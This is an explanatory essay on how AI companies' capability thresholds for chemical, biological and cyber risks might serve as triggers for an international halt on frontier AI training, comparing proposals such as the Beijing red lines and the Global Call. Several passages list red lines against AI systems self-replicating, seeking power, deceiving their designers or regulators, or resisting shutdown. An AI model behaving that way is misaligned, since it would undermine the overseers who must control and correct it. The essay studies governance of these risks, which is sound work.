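# AI company safety thresholds as models for international halt triggers

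## What a company threshold is and what a halt trigger would be

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), each publish one. Their frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which the company has to respond. One example is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company usually responds with safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, or better protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). A promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears is called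 an if-then commitment.

A halt trigger would be a condition in an international agreement that, once met, obliges the parties to stop some or all training of frontier AI. No such agreement is in force. Several proposals for one use much the same list of capabilities as the companies' frameworks, which is attractive because companies have already applied the frameworks' wording to real models. But the parts of a threshold other than its wording change a good deal when governments take the place of a company.

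### How the frameworks came about

Anthropic was the first company to publish such thresholds, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to September 19, 2023. That October, OpenAI (2023) described a "Preparedness Framework" in development in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which also reported on the voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust it had made in July. The framework's first version, dated December 18, described how OpenAI (2023) would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. Google DeepMind dates version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework to May 17, 2024.

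The companies were writing rules for models that did not exist yet. OpenAI recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had published its framework well before its models came near the dangerous levels, as a guide to spotting progress and planning what "our company would do". A threshold suits that situation because the company can put off an expensive measure until a model needs it, but has made a public promise that would be awkward to break. Anthropic calls this pressure to have safeguards ready in time a "forcing function" and counts it among the past successes of its policy.

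The practice spread to much of the industry four days after Google DeepMind's first version, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The British and South Korean governments had brokered the commitments, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu signed alongside the three companies above. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That comes close to a promise to halt, but the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI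 (2025) published a progress report in which it pointed to its existing framework.

All three companies have since rewritten their texts. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 17, 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest, dating from April 15, 2025, and OpenAI is preparing a successor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of August 18, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 28, said that the company was working on a framework to codify new practices for safe training. OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026)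 described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Companies use different terms for their thresholds. Anthropic calls them capability thresholds. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels.

### One threshold in six parts

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is a good example to analyze because a model has reached it. Like other thresholds, it has six parts: a capability, a level, evidence, a decision-maker, a response, and a way to revise the threshold.

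The capability is a model's ability to help develop tools and carry out operations for cyberdefence and cyberattack. OpenAI tracks a capability this closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm, tests must be able to measure the capability, the threat must be severe, the outcome must have been impossible with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI considers harm severe once thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

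A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The High level below it covers, among other things, automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. In OpenAI's scheme, a High capability makes existing dangers significantly worse, while a Critical one creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The cybersecurity definition contains no numbers, so it takes judgement to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

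OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, it can turn to "deep dives", such as trials by human experts or outside evaluators. The scores alone don't decide the finding, because the framework calls for a holistic judgement on all the available evidence. OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation (testers' efforts to draw out a model's best performance) as a lower bound on what the model can do. A strong result is therefore much better evidence that a model has a capability than a weak result is that it lacks one.

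OpenAI makes the decision internally. Its leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

The response is the part that most resembles a halt trigger. At the Critical level for cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But the halt applies only to OpenAI, which also writes the standard for ending it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that its model Astra had become the first to meet the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, which it now judged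 sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release was consistent with the framework, because a company threshold marks a point that a model may pass once the safeguards are in place.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and the leadership approves them, with a review at least once a year. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level, but in 2026 it still applied the April 2025 definition to Astra.

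### The same parts in a treaty

A company uses a threshold to decide which safeguards its own model needs before work or release can go ahead. If a group of states copied OpenAI's definition of cyberattack capability word for word as a halt trigger, they would be using it to decide when everyone must stop.

Companies are quite open that their frameworks serve their own purposes. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so the prospect of mitigation is built into the definition. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, only external deployment requires measures such as monitoring. Development can continue as long as the company judges the security of the weights acceptable.

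The table lists the six parts for the imagined treaty and adds four matters its drafters would have to settle. The right-hand column is an illustration, and existing proposals differ from it.

| Part | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | A hypothetical halt trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cyberattack ability of OpenAI's models | The same ability in any model trained under any party's jurisdiction |
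| Level | Two conditions, stated in words | The same conditions, with an agreed reading of "many" and "hardened" |
| Evidence | Company tests and expert trials | Tests that rival governments accept and can repeat |
| Decider | Chief executive; the board may reverse | A body or voting rule agreed beforehand |
| Response | OpenAI stops until it has set a standard for safeguards | Every party stops the training that the treaty covers |
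| Revision | OpenAI's leadership | Amendment by the parties, or by a technical body they empower |
| Parties | One company | The states where frontier training takes place or could move |
| Verification | OpenAI examines its own models | Inspection or monitoring of other parties' developers |
| Developers below the line | No obligation | They stop too |
| Resumption | When OpenAI finds its safeguards sufficient | When the parties' agreed conditions are met |

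A government has reason to choose different capabilities to track than a company does. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats out of its closely tracked categories in 2025, and one reason it gave was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That limit is sensible for a company, but a nuclear-armed state does not face it, so a treaty that copied OpenAI's list would include a gap that comes from OpenAI's position as a company.

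The parties to a halt matter because a halt by one developer may do little good, or even harm. Anthropic gives this as its reason for restructuring its policy in 2026. It had previously committed to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Its policy now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. A treaty is one way to get other developers to halt too, provided that it includes the states whose developers could otherwise take the lead.

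Involving several parties creates a verification problem. OpenAI can establish what Astra is able to do because it has the weights, the test logs and the staff. A foreign government has only the September announcement. It would know even less about a rival that announced nothing, because the rival might have no model past the threshold or might be hiding one. Inspectors could test the models directly, but a model at this level can break into well-defended systems, so a state may be reluctant to give foreign officials access to it.

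The biggest difference between a treaty and the company frameworks is that a treaty would bind developers who have not crossed the threshold. If only the leader stopped, the runner-up would take the lead and probably cross next, so a lasting halt has to cover both. A developer well short of the threshold would therefore have to stop work because of a model it has never examined. OpenAI's framework contains no such duty, and a rival's crossing can even loosen OpenAI's obligations. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also considers what other publicly available models can do, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if similar models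 are already out with few protections.

Anthropic's policy is somewhat closer to a treaty, because it includes commitments that apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are keeping to the same standards. Anthropic also thinks that its industry-wide recommendations would probably be best carried out by third parties that govern all the relevant developers, and that countries which regulate separately should harmonise their standards of evidence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes a similar view of speed. It proposes pacing frontier development through collective action among the companies, and through government measures that help with monitoring and encourage international collaboration. Both companies treat the collective problem as one that their own frameworks cannot solve.

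The parties would also have to decide whether a halt begins when a model is suspected of meeting the threshold or when tests confirm that it does. With Astra, the two were 25 days apart. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, and the finding that Astra did meet the threshold came on September 1. The gap was manageable for OpenAI because it tightened security at the first sign and went on testing. Under a treaty, one of those dates would stop training in every member state. Halting on suspicion would sometimes stop training over a false alarm. Waiting for confirmation would leave weeks in which developers could train further, and would give a government that wanted more time a reason to keep the tests inconclusive.

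States would also need rules for ending a halt. Astra went from first suspicion to release in 27 days, on OpenAI's own judgement that its safeguards were good enough. States would have to agree what evidence would allow training to resume, who would assess it, and whether all developers would restart together or only those that could show adequate safeguards. Without such rules, a government might refuse to declare that a threshold had been crossed, fearing that the halt would never end, or might declare it and then let training resume as soon as it was satisfied with its own companies' safeguards.

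## International proposals that use the companies' categories

Proposals to stop AI development once a model shows a dangerous capability are about as old as the company frameworks. In 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions, the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "Coordinated Pausing". They designed it for frontier AI developers, and it would not need a treaty between states. Models would be evaluated for dangerous capabilities, and the results would decide whether a developer could continue working on a model or release it. If a model failed, other developers would pause too, which most later proposals do not include.

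Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. To explain which capabilities count as dangerous in a scheme like Alaga and Schuett's, they use a list from another 2023 paper, "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. The list includes weapons acquisition, cyber-offence, AI development, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), deception, persuasion and long-term planning. Nearly every proposal since then has included much the same items.

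### Beijing and Seoul

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and the West, met in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the closing statement. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and UK government officials. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the scientists presented the text to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

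IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines. Under these, no AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". No system should act to increase its power unduly, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should any system be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

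Under this wording, a system that could copy itself without approval has crossed the first line even if it never does so, while the line on power covers only what a system actually does. The companies' capability tests could help show whether a system has crossed the first line, but they are much less useful for the line on power.

The signatories would require developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Domestic regulators would apply globally aligned requirements and register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. An international audit would check the regulators' rules, and a country's access to global markets would depend on the result. These measures are aimed at systems that breach a red line, and IDAIS did not propose that other developers stop training when one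 system crosses.

The Beijing lines are stricter than the companies' thresholds. OpenAI counts economic harm as severe once losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the Beijing line on cyberattacks requires only "serious financial losses". A model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, such as Astra, could almost certainly cause such losses. The Beijing text has no exception for models with good safeguards, so a treaty with that wording would probably have made Astra illegal.

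On May 22, 2024, the day after sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* at the AI Seoul Summit. They recognised two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting autonomously. The ministers planned to identify thresholds together with companies, researchers and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025.

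None of this amounts to a halt trigger, because the ministers named capabilities without setting a level, deciding who would judge whether a model had reached it, or specifying a consequence. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and that countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe". She did not say what a country would do when a model reached one of those thresholds. China took part in the discussions but is not a signatory.

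The ministers' choice of capabilities also differs from the companies'. They did not name cyberattacks, although company frameworks already covered them, and their weapons clause covers only help to non-state actors. Governments can easily agree that no model should arm terrorists, but they may be more reluctant to limit models that would help their own military or intelligence services.

### Company commitments as prototypes

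Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, went further and presented the companies' if-then commitments as prototypes for regulation. In a September 2024 primer, he worked through one example in detail. The "if" condition is met when a model could advise a malicious person with a college education, but no deep expertise, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggested illustrative figures of six months, $50,000 and a chance above 10 percent.

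The "then" has two conditions. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or keep it. Karnofsky thought that in practice this would probably mean pausing further development once there were warning signs.

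In Karnofsky's plan, companies would begin by testing themselves. After a year or two, industry standards and outside audits would become more important, and policymakers could then write regulations based on what had proved practical. He thought the framework would probably need international coordination eventually, and that regulators should be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves. He also accepted that early voluntary commitments might need escape clauses, in case a less careful rival came close to building a more capable model. OpenAI's current clause on rivals' releases is similar. If treaty drafters copied a company framework in full, they would also copy its escape clause, which could release every party from the treaty as soon as one of them cheated.

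In December, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capability thresholds, which he called tripwires:

- helping a non-expert produce and release a chemical or biological weapon
- raising moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts
- raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
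- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He also wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run for that capability. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could show that it lacked the capability, so he argued that developers should assume a strong possibility that it was dangerous and act accordingly. States could use a similar rule to decide in advance whether to halt on suspicion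 or wait for proof.

Two of the six tripwires concern help to state programmes, which the ministers in Seoul had left out. Karnofsky thought the case for very high damages was probably weaker for his two cyber tripwires than for some of the others. But a model has since reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, so the 2024 ranking of dangers was a poor guide to which threshold governments would have to deal with early.

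Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. That is a reason for caution about his choice of model for regulation. However, he did not defend the companies' thresholds as they stood, and he noted that companies had published them with little explanation of how they chose them.

Scholefield and colleagues end their review with their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025. Like most treaty proposals, it first filters models by the computing power used to train them. Government AI safety institutes would test models above the compute threshold at intervals during development, with some access to their inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction, states would have to ensure that the developer paused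 work on that model. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would have to include the United States and China.

The trigger here is a judgement by experts, and the treaty contains no list of capabilities. There are good reasons to leave one out. The proposal describes evaluation as an immature science and cites the UK institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. It also cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon.

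Leaving the decision to the institutes avoids writing a poor test into a treaty, but rival states then have to trust each other's institutes. Some tests require security clearances and deep access to a model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results. China would then have to accept an American institute's finding that an American model was safe, and vice versa. China had no official national institute when they wrote, although five Chinese bodies together did similar work.

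Their review also includes a proposal that shows a problem with fixed capability levels. The campaign group PauseAI proposed a threshold that included capabilities expected to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but conceded that it might be hard to enforce. Every frontier model now far exceeds GPT-4, so a treaty with that threshold would today cover the whole frontier, whatever dangers a particular model posed.

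### The Global Call and the companies' frameworks

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* relies on the companies' work more openly than any of these proposals. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that "build upon and enforce" existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the campaign during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and manage it. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the call.

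In their FAQ, updated in 2026, the organisers name all three company frameworks as places where red lines on AI behaviour are already taking practical form. They also quote OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level for cybersecurity. They do not endorse particular red lines, but their examples include several capability triggers. Some are close to OpenAI's wording, such as autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened critical infrastructure, and finding and exploiting zero-day flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

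The proposed restrictions vary by example. The organisers suggest banning the "uncontrolled release" of systems in the cyberattack example and the deployment of systems in the weapons of mass destruction example. Only two of the examples on AI behaviour would stop development itself. One covers systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and the other covers systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. National regulators would license and audit developers, and an independent technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could verify compliance.

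OpenAI's halt clause fits poorly with this campaign, because the organisers define a red line as a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", whereas OpenAI's halt ends once the company has set its safeguards. Less than a year after the campaign began, the release of Astra showed that a company could cross the organisers' example of a red line in company practice. The organisers acknowledge that the companies' definitions need harmonising and strengthening, but even a harmonised definition would leave open whether good safeguards allow a model to cross the line.

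The signatories' standard of proof is also stricter than the companies'. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website that supports the campaign, argues that developers should show with high confidence, before deployment, that a system will never cross a behavioural line. It acknowledges that developers of many current language models probably could not do this, and says they should then find safer designs. If governments applied that standard to today's models, they would stop most frontier deployment without finding that any particular model was dangerous.

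The paper also explains why some lines are easier to test than others. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so regulators can define it fairly clearly. Power seeking is harder to define, and the paper tentatively defines it as an action that leaves a system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. That definition would include an AI agent renting extra computing power to finish a legitimate task. The paper suggests marking out what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, and using case studies to narrow the grey area.

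*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and *The Closing Window*, both from the summer of 2026, assume limits on training computation instead of a capability trigger.

### Who borrowed from whom

The obvious overlap between these proposals and the companies' frameworks does not prove that the companies were the source. Shevlane and colleagues posted their list in May 2023, four months before Anthropic's first policy. A US executive order of late 2023 also came before the first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As Karnofsky points out in his Carnegie Endowment primer, the order described models that could help non-experts make weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception.

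The table shows which of the main categories each text names. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is missing because it has no fixed list.

| Text | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattack | AI research or self-improvement | Self-replication | Evading human control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deception | Yes |
| US executive order, late 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
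| IDAIS, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deception | No |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Chemical and biological | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only as a way to evade oversight |
| Karnofsky, December 2024 | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | No | Suggested for later | Yes |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systems nobody can shut down | Yes |

Every category in the table was on Shevlane's May 2023 list, so a treaty author could have taken them all from there without reading a company framework. The evidence of borrowing from the companies is strongest for Karnofsky and the Global Call, because both name the three frameworks and quote from them. Scholefield and colleagues cite the 2023 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, but only to show that companies test for some of the capabilities on Shevlane's list. The Beijing statement does not mention the companies'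 frameworks.

The Seoul ministers seem to have drawn on both the Beijing scientists' statement and the commitments companies had made the day before. They wrote of replication "without explicit human approval or permission", which is very close to the scientists' phrase, and UK officials had signed the Beijing statement two months before their government co-chaired the Seoul summit. The ministers' thresholds mark the point at which risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations, which closely resembles the companies' reference to risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Neither resemblance proves copying, since officials may have worked on both Seoul texts at once.

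The history of the if-then form is easier to trace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was called ARC Evals in 2023, helped to develop it. Karnofsky worked with METR that year to define "responsible scaling policies", an early name for the companies' frameworks, and to make a public case for them. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) cites a METR text, among others, for one part of those policies, which is setting out in advance when it would be too dangerous to continue without further safety measures. He credits the policies' core idea, making the training of more powerful models conditional on evaluations, to a 2023 post by the researcher Evan Hubinger. The METR text dates from September 26, 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. METR and Anthropic were evidently working on the if-then form at about the same time, so the order of publication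 does not show who thought of it first.

Many of the same people appear throughout this history. Bengio, Hinton and Yao took part in the Beijing meeting and later signed the Global Call. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, also signed it. Pistillo, who works at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thanks a working group on red lines run by the Safe AI Forum, which had hosted the Beijing meeting. Agreement among scientists, companies and campaigners about the dangers is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently, and they may all have missed the same things.

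This also affects how much weight to give the organisers' report on their workshops. They held six workshops in five countries, and report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, children's safety, and uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the organisers convened all the workshops, and the participants included researchers from frontier AI companies. The list is therefore good evidence of what people in the field would support, but weaker evidence that it covers every important danger.

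Governments and companies also agreed in Seoul to take their thresholds partly from each other. The companies promised to define theirs with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and to align them with relevant international agreements. A day later, ministers set out plans to identify thresholds with the private sector. Neither side had committed to an independent starting point. Pistillo suggests that standards bodies could provide one by drawing up a common taxonomy of "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that lead up to a dangerous one, which companies would adopt by reference. States could also use such a list, and it might give them earlier warning than the companies' present thresholds do.

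### What governments have agreed to in 2026

The Global Call's organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a summary of clear, verifiable ones. They had also hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly or a group of willing states would open the way to treaty negotiations. In early December there was still no international agreement on red lines for frontier AI.

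The best-known result of the year is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that France issued on November 9. The Dutch government published its *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) the next day, with the same opening, in which the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

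The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and mechanisms for shutting systems down. They set no common limits on risk, so the text has no capability trigger that would require anyone to use the shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the Global Call, complained that the declaration was too weak. President Macron set out similar priorities for the Paris talks. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

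The United States and China, whose participation matters most for a halt, have agreed on less. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That rule covers one use of AI and applies to models of any capability. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit, according to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

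Other governments and the UN are seeking something broader. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris talks that Britain wants to take international norms for AI to the G20 in 2027. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Governments would still have to negotiate any capability trigger in such a framework.

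## Weapons and cyberattack thresholds compared

A company's threshold for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks depends on whose ability the model increases, what the company compares that ability with, and how much harm could follow. The comparison matters because most of these thresholds measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do without it.

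The table sets out the current thresholds. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks.

| Threshold | Whose ability | Key wording | Compared with | Harm assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical and biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" | Not stated | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
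| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | A "novice" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or the model working alone | "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | 2021 tools, for the category as a whole | Possibly millions of deaths |
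| Google DeepMind, critical level, all four weapon types | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | A world without generative AI | "severe scale", with no figure |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level, all four weapon types | The same actors | The same uplift | A world without generative AI | "significant but not severe harm" |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | The model itself | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | 2021 tools, for the category as a whole | As for High biological and chemical |
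| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | The model itself, with tools | "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | 2021 tools, for the category as a whole | Catastrophe caused by a single actor |
| Google DeepMind, critical level, cyber | Not stated | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | A world without generative AI | "severe scale", with no figure |

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

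Anthropic and OpenAI base their lower thresholds on people with much the same level of training. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, and OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. A recent biology graduate therefore qualifies under both. Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources instead of their training. Its 2024 wording, which Karnofsky quotes, was closer to the other two because it concerned a "non-expert" developing known biological threats.

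The upper thresholds differ more. Anthropic's requires that a model enable a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading universities to do work that otherwise requires one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, from designing the agent to spreading it. OpenAI's requires only that a model enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class of biological agents, which includes smallpox and anthrax. A model that could help an expert design such an agent, but not disperse it, might therefore meet OpenAI's Critical level and fall short of Anthropic's. A model can also meet OpenAI's level if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it makes a regulated or novel biological agent without human intervention.

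None of these thresholds explicitly covers help to a state. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, but its current policy refers only to a well-resourced team. A government negotiating a treaty would worry about its rivals' weapons programmes as well as terrorists, and it would find little in the companies' current wording that it could copy to cover those programmes.

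Only Google DeepMind has a threshold that covers nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI now treats them only as a research category, with no High or Critical level. It describes the danger as a model that could help create a radiological threat, or greatly speed up work on a nuclear one, "while remaining undetected". If a model had that ability, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. This arrangement is sensible for an American company, but in a treaty it would leave one party's government to judge the nuclear risk for all parties.

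OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal-compliance document, gives a further reason for treating nuclear weapons differently. Besides classified knowledge, building one requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply. A chatbot is therefore less likely to help a small group build a nuclear weapon, but this is less reassuring about a state that already has the material.

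Anthropic's policy also no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Its threshold for automated research still includes "weapons development" as a field where very fast progress could endanger international security, but the company currently tests that threshold only for research on AI itself.

OpenAI's two documents are also based on different amounts of harm, although the wording of their capability levels is nearly identical. The legal document sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Treaty drafters who borrowed "OpenAI's threshold" would still have to decide which amount of harm it was meant to prevent.

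### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's cyber thresholds measure what a model can do, largely without reference to who is using it. A model can reach the High level by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. The equivalent level in OpenAI's legal document does refer to an actor, because it involves a substantial uplift to "small organizations".

Google DeepMind's cyber level is based on uplift but does not specify who receives it. A model might qualify by giving an amateur the skills of a professional criminal, or by making an intelligence agency much more productive. These are different dangers, and governments would probably disagree about the second because some of them would benefit from it.

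The harm a cyber capability would cause is also harder to estimate, because defenders can use AI too. Google DeepMind cites automated defence as a reason not to recommend stronger security for models at its cyber level. Karnofsky similarly says that after a few early incidents of fraud, banks might invest enough in detection to prevent the worst losses. By contrast, OpenAI expects society to have few safeguards against a novel pathogen.

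Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it may address the danger in other ways, since it describes its policy as only one part of its approach to safety. If treaty drafters included only the dangers for which all three companies have thresholds, the weapons and cyberattack categories would shrink to chemical and biological weapons, as they did in the Seoul ministers' statement. Astra's hacking ability would not have triggered such a treaty.

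### What the international proposals kept

The international texts use the same categories in much less detail. The table compares the Beijing scientists' statement and the Seoul ministers' statement with Karnofsky's tripwires, which are closer to the companies' frameworks.

| Text | Who receives help with weapons | How much help | Compared with | Cyberattack clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Anyone | Substantial | Not stated | Attacks by a system on its own that cause "serious financial losses" |
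| Seoul statement, May 2024 | Non-state actors | Meaningful | Not stated | None |
| Karnofsky, December 2024 | A non-expert, or a moderately resourced state | Enough to produce and release a catastrophic weapon, or to deploy "far more damaging" ones | Risks that society already faces | A dramatic gain for a moderately resourced state, or much faster discovery or exploitation of flaws |

The clearest omission is a baseline, as neither the scientists nor the ministers specified what a model's help should be compared with. The scientists also dropped the distinction between novices and experts, although this has the advantage of covering help to state programmes. The ministers did specify non-state actors, but that category is broad enough to include both a lone student and a rich organisation with its own laboratory.

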